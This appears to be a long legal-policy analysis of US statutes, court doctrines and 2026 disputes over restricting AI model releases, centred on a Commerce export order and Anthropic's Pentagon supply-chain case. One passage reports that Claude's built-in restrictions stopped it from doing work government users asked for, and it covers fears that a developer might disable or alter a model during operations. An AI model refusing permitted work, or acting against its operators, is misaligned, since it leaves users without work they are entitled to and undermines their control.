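Some people who want the government to control AI research look to nuclear law for a model. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider the Atomic Energy Act a reasonable precedent for classifying such research. Normally an official has to decide that a document is secret. Under the Act, information about nuclear weapons is restricted from the moment it exists, even if a private scientist worked it out without seeing a government file. This information, which lawyers call "born secret", stays restricted until the government declassifies it.

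The act covers information about the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of the nuclear material for them, and the use of that material to generate energy. A trained model is not itself such information, but it might produce some. If a model answered a question with a workable bomb design, the answer would probably be restricted as soon as the model generated it. The government might then argue that the weights contain the design and ask a court to stop the developer from sharing them. The developer would reply that it could filter out such answers. The argument would not help the government against a model whose only alarming ability was hacking.

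Congress could write a similar law for AI, but secrecy would have to work much better than it did for the bomb. A bomb design is useless to someone who can't get uranium or plutonium, which probably explains much of the success that Mark and Scher credit to nuclear secrecy. They compare chips to fissile material and advances in algorithms to nuclear science, but model weights are a finished product that anyone with enough rented chips can run. They also warn that classifying research would be a prior restraint, which the government could defend only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

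The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to inventors who seek a patent. Defence agencies can inspect applications, and if one finds that publication would harm national security, the patent office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. In peacetime an order lasts up to a year, but the government can keep renewing it. Roughly 6,000 orders were in force in the early 2020s, most of them renewals, since only about a hundred a year were new.

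Unusually, the act provides for compensation. The owner can claim for the damage the order caused and for any use the government made of the invention, but only once the patent office would otherwise have granted the patent. If the owner and the agency can't agree on an amount, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the owner can sue for the rest. Anthropic had no comparable claim under the export laws that Commerce used in June.

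But a developer doesn't need a patent to launch a model, and the government can't impose a secrecy order without a patent application. Even if OpenAI applied to patent a training method and received an order, it could probably keep selling access to the resulting model, because that would not disclose the method. An order would also be a poor way to stop someone publishing a model's weights, because a patent application describes how an invention works and would not normally include billions of learned numbers.

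### How the powers compare

Congress did not write any of these laws to govern the release of AI models. They give a president a fairly good way to keep a model from named foreign enemies and another to keep a Chinese company from selling its model to Americans. They are weakest for stopping an American company from serving Americans, where the best candidate is an untested reading of the Defense Production Act of 1950.

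A president could combine several of these statutes, for example by demanding test results under section 705, imposing sanctions abroad and placing a large priority order at home. Each step would need its own legal justification, and the developer could challenge whichever was weakest. But Rozenshtein observed in February that Hegseth didn't need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change Anthropic's behaviour. An official who wants to make threats benefits from having many powers, even doubtful ones, because the company's lawyers have to take each one seriously.

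| Statute | Trigger | Reach | Time limit | Court review | Report to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | President judges it necessary or appropriate for national defence; scarcity findings needed to control the civilian market | Companies in the United States; doubtful as a way to block a launch | Most powers expire on 11 December 2026 | Company can sue; government can seek an injunction | A federal committee reports on the use of Title I |
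| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Declared emergency over a mainly foreign threat | Dealings with a foreign interest, except informational materials | One year, renewable by the president | Company can sue | When the president uses the powers, then every six months |
| Supply-chain technology rules (under the emergency-powers act) | Unacceptable risk from an adversary's technology | Foreign products in the United States | None for a ban, but the president must renew the emergency yearly | Company can sue | Through the emergency reports |
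| Atomic Energy Act | Automatic for nuclear information | Home and abroad, for nuclear information only | None, until declassification | When the government prosecutes or seeks an injunction | None for each restriction |
| Invention Secrecy Act | Patent application that an agency finds harmful to publish | Disclosure of the invention at home or abroad | One year, renewable; longer in war or emergency | Appeal to the commerce secretary; lawsuit over compensation | None required |

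## What the courts and the Constitution limit

Companies can challenge most of these powers in court on fairly ordinary grounds. Export law, which the Commerce Department used in June 2026, is the main exception.

A company that objects to a federal decision normally sues under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the general law on how agencies work. A judge can set a decision aside as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency ignored important evidence or can't explain its reasoning. Anthropic's complaints in June about thin evidence and unequal treatment would have fit that standard well.

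### The exemption in export law

Section 4821 of the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* exempts decisions made under the 2018 export law from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on public comment and hearings, and from its chapter on judicial review. A judge therefore can't strike down an export order just because the evidence for it was weak. The exemption doesn't cover the Freedom of Information Act, so outsiders can still request the records, although the Commerce Department would have other grounds for withholding many of them.

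The same exemption appeared in the Export Administration Act of 1979, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review* (2000). The National Academies described that act as the only major export control statute to free Commerce from ordinary court review. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises the government on procedure, addressed the subject in *Fair Administrative Procedure and Judicial Review in Commerce Department Export Control Proceedings* (1991), but Congress included the exemption again in 2018. The exemption is sensible because an export decision may depend on intelligence or diplomacy and may have to take effect before a ship leaves port. It is harder to defend when an order ends up cutting off a product for people inside the United States.

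A company can still bring constitutional claims. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the law left CIA dismissals to the director's judgement, but the Supreme Court let a former employee challenge the constitutionality of his dismissal because Congress had not clearly ruled out such claims. Section 4821 doesn't clearly rule them out either.

A company can also argue that officials went beyond the power Congress gave them, which lawyers call an ultra vires claim. The federal appeals court in Washington heard such a claim against Commerce under the 1979 act in *Dart v. United States* (1988). But the Supreme Court made these claims harder to win in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025). A challenger generally has to show that the agency did something a statute specifically forbids, so showing that the agency's reading of the law is debatable may not be enough.

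This weakens the best-known objection to the June order, that using a hosted model isn't an export, because Commerce could reply that the meaning of "export" is at least open to argument. Section 4817's ban on controlling "informational materials" fits the test better because it is a specific prohibition, but it would rule out only one of the two provisions that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited.

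The Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process may be more useful than either. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), a Chinese-owned company had bought wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon, and President Obama ordered it to sell them. Although the law barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, the appeals court in Washington held that the company should have received notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to answer it. Anthropic could have made much the same complaint. It says it had a 90-minute deadline, and the letter it received gave no details.

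A due process claim depends on the developer having an entitlement that the government could take away. Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to specify what entitlement a developer has in its model and when it begins. A company whose product is already on sale has customers and contracts, so its claim is stronger than that of a company still waiting to launch. Even a developer that wins might not get the restriction lifted, since the court in *Ralls* ordered a fairer procedure but left the government free to reach the same decision.

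A developer that ignored an order would eventually get a hearing, because section 4821 makes an exception for civil penalties. It would also risk criminal charges, which can bring up to 20 years in prison under the export law.

The emergency-powers act has no exemption like the one in section 4821, so courts would review a Treasury sanction on a model more closely than a Commerce letter with the same effect. This gives an administration a reason to use export law even where sanctions law fits better.

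### The tariff decision

Under the major questions doctrine, courts hesitate to read vague statutory language as granting powers of vast economic and political importance. The Supreme Court first used the name in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), when it held that the phrase "best system of emission reduction" did not authorize the Environmental Protection Agency to force a nationwide shift away from coal.

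The major questions doctrine came up again on 20 February 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. Trump had imposed tariffs under the emergency-powers act, which lets a president "regulate" imports but doesn't mention tariffs. Six justices held that the act did not authorise the tariffs. Only three of them, Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, relied on the doctrine. Justices Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson reached the same result by ordinary statutory interpretation.

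The facts make a fairly strong case for applying the doctrine to the June order. Notice & Comment's *Tallying the Votes from Learning Resources*, by the lawyer Max Sarinsky, counts at least five justices who would require that a claimed power be unheralded, transform the agency's role, and have great economic and political significance. The breadth of the June letter was new, and it contradicted Commerce's own advice to cloud companies. An export licensing office had also, in effect, decided whether Americans could use a domestic product.

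Significance is harder to measure. An 18-day ban on two models is tiny compared with tariffs that the government expected to cut the deficit by $4 trillion, and modest compared with the $430 billion student loan plan that the court rejected in 2023. But in the tariff case Roberts weighed the power the president claimed, not just one use of it. If Commerce can treat any foreigner's use of a hosted model as an export, it can control the whole American AI industry's foreign sales. Mark and Scher, writing before the tariff decision, had "no doubt" that a system of government approval for AI models would raise a major question.

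The main argument against applying the major questions doctrine to export controls is that they belong to foreign affairs. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, in a dissent joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, wrote that the Supreme Court had never applied the doctrine in that area. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, describes Kavanaugh's argument as the better one. According to Lawfare, the justices disagreed about whether the doctrine applies at all to presidential action on foreign affairs and national security.

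Roberts rejected that exception because the Constitution gives the power to impose peacetime tariffs to Congress alone. That reasoning may not help an AI company, since he expressly left open "whatever may be said of other powers that implicate foreign affairs". The Constitution also gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, including exports, but keeping a weapon from a hostile intelligence service is much closer to the president's own responsibilities than taxing imports.

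*Major Questions Doctrine, Foreign Affairs, and the New Economic Statecraft*, a 2026 law review note, distinguishes the traditional use of domestic economic strength to influence foreigners from recent presidents' use of foreign threats to justify restructuring the domestic economy. The June order's wording fits the traditional approach because it denied a product to foreigners, but in practice the order took the product away from Americans too. A judge who focuses on the wording will probably not apply the major questions doctrine, though the order's effect on Americans is a good reason to apply it.

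A challenger to an AI export order shouldn't rely on the major questions doctrine alone. In the tariff case, three justices accepted the doctrine and declined to exempt tariffs from it, three reached their decision without it, and three would not apply it to foreign affairs at all. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026), by the law professor Ronald Levin, argues that the doctrine now looks weaker, since nothing in Roberts's opinion suggests that the result would have been different without it. The safer argument is that the export statute doesn't cover the use of a hosted model.

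Section 4821 complicates even the major questions argument, because the importers in the tariff case had no such exemption to overcome. A court would have to choose between the major questions doctrine, which requires the government to show clear permission, and the standard for ultra vires claims, which requires the challenger to show a clear prohibition. *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of the law, may not apply either. The Court based that ruling on the judicial review chapter of the Administrative Procedure Act, which section 4821 makes inapplicable to export controls. Judges would probably still interpret the export law for themselves, since that was their job long before the Act passed in 1946, but Commerce has an argument for deference that most agencies don't.

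### Legion's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology company and Anthropic customer, sued over the June order on 23 June, eleven days after Lutnick's letter. Anthropic itself never sued. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement.

Legion's complaint, which Rasser quotes, claimed that the order "exceeds every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably rest". Legion invoked the major questions doctrine and argued that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, the complaint also argued that no existing export classification covered access to cloud-hosted models. That last argument does little to undermine the order, because an is-informed letter doesn't need an existing classification.

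Customers have a harder time getting into court than developers, because courts are reluctant to hear a plaintiff whose loss came from another company's choice. Lutnick's letter bound Anthropic, not Legion, so Commerce could argue that it had barred only foreigners and that Anthropic chose to shut everyone out. Legion anticipated this by pleading that Anthropic "took no independent action" and had complied under threat. Legion also employs developers who work from Canada, so the order would have affected its staff even if Anthropic had been able to check nationality. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it called integral to its platform. A customer with no such contract and an entirely American staff would have had a weaker case.

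Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and no ruling in the case has been reported since. The main question now is whether the case is moot. Federal courts may rule only on live disputes, and a judge can't usefully vacate an order that no longer restricts anyone.

Legion could reply that a defendant can't end a lawsuit just by temporarily stopping the conduct it challenges. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government had taken a man off its No Fly List and promised not to relist him based on the information it then had. The Supreme Court unanimously let his case continue because the government had not shown that it wouldn't do the same thing again. Lutnick offered even less reassurance when he wrote that the department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic fell short. Courts also make an exception for disputes that are likely to recur for the same plaintiff and too short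 to litigate, and 18 days is short enough to meet the second condition.

Commerce would argue that the order concerned a particular weakness in Fable 5, that Anthropic has since fixed it and released newer versions, and that any future order would involve a different model and different evidence. That is a reasonable argument about the security dispute, but the legal dispute would be the same because Commerce has never withdrawn its view that foreigners' use of a hosted model is an export. Legion should probably survive a motion to dismiss for mootness, though it may not want to pay for years of litigation now that it has its model back.

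### Code, weights and answers

Legion's claims rest mostly on statutes. A First Amendment claim could limit Congress as well as the Commerce Department, but only if restricting a model restricts speech.

The nearest precedents concern encryption, which the government once controlled as a weapon. In the 1990s the government told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, that he needed a licence to publish an encryption program, Snuffle, and a paper describing it. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Bernstein. It held that source code, which programmers read and discuss, was protected expression, but it did not extend that protection to object code, which only instructs a machine. The rules it found unconstitutional were part of the Export Administration Regulations, which Lutnick also used in June. The ruling is not binding, because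 the full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case and the government loosened its rules before there was a final decision.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs online, another appeals court agreed that source code is protected. But the court added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. Mark and Scher list later cases in which courts upheld restrictions on software because of its function, including the prosecution of an engineer for exporting nuclear simulation software and limits on files for making guns.

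EFF, a digital-rights group that helped bring the encryption challenges, drew on them in responding to the June order. It argued that people need access to tools like AI models to speak freely, and that export controls are especially suspect when officials impose them without clear standards. It also conceded that real cyber risks might justify limited rules. The comparison with encryption is stronger for a researcher who wants to publish a model and explain how it works than for a company selling access to a system that its customers can't inspect.

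Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run a model, since people write them in readable languages, teach them and argue about them. They think it probably doesn't protect the weights, because people don't discuss the trillions of individual numbers, which serve as instructions for a machine, much like the object code in Bernstein's case. They expect courts to protect a model's answers as the user's speech, but not to give the model itself any rights.

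The most doubtful argument is that model weights aren't speech because nobody can read them. A digital film file is also a long string of numbers that nobody can read, yet banning it would plainly restrict speech. A better reason for treating weights differently is that a film file reproduces something a person chose to express, whereas weights produce answers that nobody has written yet. A court could still find that publishing weights for other researchers to study is a form of communication, which would give open-weight developers an argument that companies offering only hosted access lack.

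Most users would find protection in their right to receive a model's answers. The Supreme Court has long held that Americans have a right to receive speech, even foreign propaganda, so it doesn't matter much that a model has no rights itself. But the June order was hard to challenge on this basis. Foreigners outside the United States generally have no First Amendment rights, so a bank in Paris couldn't bring this claim. Americans have those rights, but on paper the order left them free to use the models. The Canadian student in Boston, who had constitutional protection and was directly banned from using the models, would have been a good plaintiff.

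### Bans before publication

If a model's answers or weights are speech, stopping a release looks like a prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. In the best-known case, the government tried in June 1971 to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court ruled against the government. Justice Potter Stewart would have allowed a ban only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people.

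Few AI models would meet that test. Officials can rarely show that a launch will surely cause a disaster, because the harm depends on what some unknown user does next. The government did win once, in 1979, when a district judge blocked *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The judge reasoned that a nuclear war could end everyone's freedom of speech. About six months later, another newspaper published a letter with similar information, and the government dropped the case. Mark and Scher point out that no higher court reviewed the ban and that judges had direct evidence of what a hydrogen bomb can do. A prediction about a future model would be much less persuasive.

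Courts are somewhat more tolerant of licensing than of outright bans. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Baltimore cinema owner had shown a film without submitting it to the state's censors. The Supreme Court allowed states to keep licensing films, but it required the censor to decide quickly, to go to court to stop a film, and to prove there that the First Amendment didn't protect it. The court hearing the case also had to rule promptly. Later cases added that a licensing law must give officials clear standards.

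The June order would have failed every part of this test. Lutnick set no deadline and published no standard. Anthropic had to ask for permission under a regulation that set a presumption of denial, the reverse of what *Freedman* requires. Section 4821 removes most court review. The Ninth Circuit panel in Bernstein's case criticised the export rules on similar grounds, because some applications could wait indefinitely and rejected applicants could not appeal to a judge. Section 4821's exemption from ordinary lawsuits therefore makes export orders more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge.

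*Freedman* applies in full only when officials are judging content. The government would argue that it tests models for hacking ability, regardless of what they say. If a court accepts this, it applies intermediate scrutiny, under which a restriction must serve an important public interest without burdening far more speech than necessary. If the court finds that officials are restricting particular subjects, it applies strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. Mark and Scher expect approval rules for AI to cover both function, as in a test for hacking ability, and content, as in a filter for bioweapon instructions.

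They are fairly optimistic that even strict scrutiny would leave room for such rules. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching designated terrorist groups how to resolve disputes peacefully, even though nobody had shown that the lessons would lead to an attack. A court that accepted that danger could well accept the danger of a model that helps people make biological weapons. But the June order's breadth would be a problem under either test, because Anthropic's later classifier blocked the technique without cutting off every other answer. Commerce could fairly say that the classifier didn't exist on 12 June. That would justify a ban for as long as it took to build one, but not an indefinite ban.

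### TikTok and the value of a statute

*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) shows how much easier it is for the government to defend a restriction once Congress has acted. In April 2024 Congress passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the video app or lose access to the American market. The app had about 170 million American users. TikTok and some of its users sued under the First Amendment, and the Supreme Court upheld the law without dissent.

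The justices assumed that the TikTok law affected speech but applied only intermediate scrutiny, because Congress's concern about China collecting Americans' data had nothing to do with the content of the videos. They gave substantial weight to the judgement of Congress and the executive about a foreign threat that neither could measure exactly. When Trump tried to ban the app in 2020 without a new statute, federal judges blocked him. The two cases involved different laws and arguments, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that a restriction is more likely to survive in court if Congress has passed a law specifically authorizing it.

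The TikTok decision gives the government only limited support for restricting American models. The justices stressed that their ruling was narrow. TikTok had an owner subject to Chinese law, whereas Anthropic is American, and TikTok had months to argue its case before the ban took effect. A statute that let officials stop the release of an American model for specified security reasons would still have a good chance of surviving a constitutional challenge. Courts would have less reason to defer to a letter based on a disputed reading of an export law, because Congress never made the judgement behind it.

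### Speed, secrecy and deference

Courts can move quickly in exceptional cases. The Supreme Court decided the Pentagon Papers case 15 days after a judge first stopped publication, and it ruled on TikTok a week after hearing arguments. The tariff case took about a year, and the government now has to refund the more than $200 billion it collected during that time. An AI model can lose its lead over competitors in three months, so a developer could win its case and still lose most of what the model was worth. A temporary injunction would help, but the developer would have to persuade a judge to let a possibly dangerous product back online before anyone had properly examined the evidence.

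Secrecy makes that harder. Just Security noted that the government had published neither the June order nor its reasons, and that is-informed letters are normally private. Customers learned what the letter contained because Bloomberg published it on 16 June, a week before Legion sued. In a lawsuit, the government can show classified material to the judge alone, leaving the company's lawyers to rebut evidence they haven't seen. The Supreme Court avoided this problem in the TikTok case by deciding without the classified evidence, an approach Justice Gorsuch welcomed in a separate opinion. It could do that because Congress had left a public record. The NSA's threshold for covered frontier models is also classified, so a developer might have to argue that its model falls below a threshold the developer doesn't know.

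Judges also tend to trust the executive on national security, but not always. Courts ruled both ways in Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon. In August a judge in California found that officials had illegally punished the company for its criticism (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). A divided appeals panel in Washington later accepted the Pentagon's security grounds in a related case (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Judges can recognise retaliation from officials' own public statements, but it is much harder for them to assess whether a model's hacking ability is new. A judge who gets that wrong in the company's favour may be responsible for a serious attack.

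Informal requests are even harder to challenge. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not use threats to make private companies suppress speech for them. OpenAI could have tried this argument when the White House asked it to hold back GPT-5.6, but it would have had to prove that officials had threatened it and persuade a court that launching a model is speech. Officials insisted that OpenAI did not need permission. Without a letter or a deadline, a judge would have had little evidence beyond each side's memory of some phone calls.

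### How far judges can go under present law

Commerce could have avoided most of the constitutional objections by writing its letter more carefully. It could have restricted Mythos 5 only for users in Russia, China and the other countries its regulation names, exempted Anthropic's own staff, supplied an unclassified summary of the evidence and set a 30-day limit. Foreigners abroad can't invoke the First Amendment, and Anthropic would have had notice and a chance to reply. The company could still have argued that using a hosted model isn't an export, but a judge would have felt much less pressure to accept the argument. The courts can therefore push the executive towards narrower and better-explained orders, which would be an improvement on June's letter.

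The courts and the Constitution offer more protection against an order that openly bars Americans from using an American model. No existing statute clearly allows such an order, so a court could strike it down without deciding whether AI is speech. If a president tried to use the Defense Production Act to justify one, the ordinary rules of judicial review would apply.

Legal protection is weakest against short bans, private requests and decisions about who gets early access, the methods the administration has used most. Writing for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) warned in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits. Judges can't fix much of this on their own. They can rule an order unlawful, but they can't decide how dangerous a model must be before the government may block its release, or who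 should test it. They also can't restore the ordinary review of evidence that Congress removed from export cases.

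## How the power could be used against critics, rivals and foreign users

Courts review export orders lightly, so officials could restrict a model for reasons that have little to do with safety. At home, they could punish a critic, demand changes to a model's answers, favour one developer, give an ally early access, or keep the best models for the government.

| Misuse | How officials would do it | Who would notice | Evidence so far |
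|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing a company for its speech or contract terms | Label it a security risk or restrict its model | The company, and the public if officials announce it | Found by one court in a purchasing dispute, rejected by another; disputed for the June order |
| Demanding changes to a model's answers | Make approval depend on the changes | The developer, and perhaps outside testers | A condition of federal purchases; hypothetical for releases |
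| Favouring a competitor | Hold one company's model longer than another's | The delayed company, which couldn't see its rival's review | Hypothetical |
| Giving a party or agency early access | Influence the choice of trusted partners | The developer and the recipients | Officials reportedly approve partners; partisan use is hypothetical |
| Keeping the best models for the state | Extend the government's preview indefinitely | The developer and a few officials | Hypothetical |

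### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

The best evidence comes from military purchasing. In early 2026 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The public could still use Claude, Anthropic's family of models, so this was not a restriction order. But it shows how officials treated a developer that refused their terms and criticised them publicly, and it led to a much fuller court record than the June order did.

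Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon had vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms already prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, and nobody at the Pentagon had called those terms a security risk. That autumn the Pentagon asked for a new clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill without human control, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated.

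On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it didn't accept the clause within three days. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first treated the company as a danger to the armed forces and the second treated it as essential to them.

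Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to their military work. Huamani reported that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

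The Pentagon gave its written reasons afterwards, in a four-page memo of 2 March by its technology chief, Emil Michael. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He said the risk had grown because Anthropic insisted on limits stricter than the law's, wanted a role in approving military decisions, became hostile in the press, and questioned the use of Claude in an active operation. The worry deserved an answer, because a commander can't rely on software that its maker might switch off during a battle.

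Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one in California and one in Washington, because the Pentagon had relied on two different statutes. On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction, which suspended Trump's and Hegseth's measures while the California case continued. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, which was central to her reasoning. If officials were worried about the chain of command, she wrote, the department "could just stop using Claude" (quoted in Fortune 2026). Because they had gone much further, she thought they meant to punish the company. The government appealed without asking for an emergency stay, and both sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the Washington court ruled.

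On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim, without a trial. By then the government had backed away from its main technical argument, that Anthropic could secretly access Claude. Anthropic had shown, without contradiction, that it can't see, change or shut down a model once it is running on military systems, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before using it. The government's remaining argument was that Anthropic's hostility in the press meant officials "cannot trust Anthropic to ensure the integrity of its models". Lin held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. She also found that Hegseth had exceeded his powers under the statute, skipped some of its procedures, and given Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand.

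On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April White House officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on its Mythos model. It is hard to believe that officials would have done either if they had really feared sabotage. More than a hundred corporate customers had contacted Anthropic, worried about the measures, and the company estimated that the full set could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

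### The appeal

The appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the Pentagon. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage military technology during a conflict (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 25 September it ruled two to one against Anthropic. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude's design to keep it from doing authorised work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

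*Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the evidence that persuaded the majority. Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and the two sides had argued over its use in an overseas operation. Lin had considered similar incidents and thought they proved little. Government lawyers repeatedly cited one in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using Claude's ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Amodei had also told the Pentagon that he didn't object to the overseas operation.

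The courts also applied different laws. Lin applied a 2010 statute about what an "adversary" might do to military systems. The Washington court applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which defines supply-chain risk to include acts that "manipulate" a product. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that Katsas took this word to apply regardless of motive, so the label depended on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant to stop deceit and subversion. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her view that the act doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

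CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns that the majority has confused openly stated licence terms with hostile acts. CCIA has an interest, since its members also sell to the government, but the worry is reasonable because almost any software company enforces some limit on how customers use its product.

The courts' findings about motive are harder to reconcile. Lin concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them, while Katsas concluded that they had acted because it refused an essential contract term. Thayer (2026), defending the Pentagon's side in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason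 for the Pentagon to stop buying Claude, but it doesn't explain why a company that makes boots for the army should have to stop using Claude in its accounts department. Lin therefore has the better explanation for Hegseth's ban on contractors, and probably for Trump's order to every agency.

Both rulings stand for now. The Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work, while Lin's ruling still blocks the wider measures. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The petition was still pending in late November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would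 probably grant it. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which that court had reversed rulings for the executive.

Neither court was judging a decision to stop a model's release. The government has wide freedom to choose its own suppliers, but it can't rely on that freedom when it stops other people from buying a product. Katsas's reasoning should therefore help officials less in a dispute over a release. But retaliation would be harder to prove in such a dispute, because a reviewer who disliked a company could quietly ask for another two weeks of testing.

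### Whether the June order was more of the same

The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest models about three months after the Pentagon's designation. EFF thought the controls were either another attempt to punish the company or a misguided security measure. CEPA, a Washington think tank on US-European relations, sees a clear pattern of the administration increasing pressure each time Anthropic declines a request. Rasser notes that Michael had called Amodei "a liar" with "a god-complex", and says an objective observer could reasonably suspect personal animosity.

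But some facts don't fit this pattern. In April, between the two disputes, officials held friendly talks with Anthropic, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos. The warning that led to the June order came from Amazon, which had invested in Anthropic and stood to lose money from a shutdown. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, though the administration was on good terms with OpenAI. Commerce also lifted its controls after 18 days, once Anthropic had built a fix and made some promises. If the department had mainly wanted to hurt the company, it could have kept the controls in place much longer.

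Even the Center for American Progress, which deeply distrusts this administration, concedes that its action on Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. Any president who heard from a respected company that a new model's safeguards had failed would have felt pressure to act before the weekend. A different president might have asked for an independent test first, or restricted only the customers who worried officials, but those are complaints about judgement.

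The evidence doesn't establish that the June order was retaliation, though bad feeling could still have influenced it. Officials who already distrust a company will probably want less proof before acting against it and give it less time to explain. Rasser argues that reform shouldn't depend on determining the officials' motives, since even a sound technical case ought to go through a proper process.

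How companies respond to the order may also make the next one harder to challenge. HSF Kramer, a law firm, advised businesses that negotiating with regulators may bring faster and better results than suing them. That is sensible advice for a company that is losing customers by the hour. But if every company follows it, no court will decide whether the government had the power to issue the order, and a company that officials really are punishing will have no precedent to rely on.

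### Changing a model's answers

A government that controls releases could demand political changes to a model in return for approval. In July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and it names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that distorts answers. A supplier that breaks these terms and loses its contract may have to pay for removing its model.

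The order applies to federal purchases and says the government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private market. A customer may normally specify what it wants to buy, and it is reasonable to want a neutral model, but here officials decide what counts as neutral. A developer that disagrees with them about a historical or scientific question can lose a contract, so it has a reason to adjust its model's answer in advance. It could build a separate government version to limit the effect, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, but changing the model for everyone might be cheaper.

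The Center for American Progress says it is easy to imagine the administration secretly demanding unconstitutional changes to a model as a condition of release. There is no public evidence that it has done so. Extending government demands from the models it buys to the models developers release would be a large legal step, but it would be easy in practice. During a safety review, an official could mention that the model seemed unfair to the president, without putting any request in writing. The developer could then change the instructions it gives the model before each conversation, which might take an afternoon.

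Users would have trouble noticing if officials had used a review to change a model's political answers, because developers constantly adjust their models for ordinary reasons. Outside researchers could ask the same political questions before and after a review and compare the answers. That might reveal a shift, but not who had asked for it. The best protection may be the developer's own employees, who would know about an odd late change and could tell a journalist. But employees of a small company with one large government contract might keep quiet.

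### Competitors, parties and agencies

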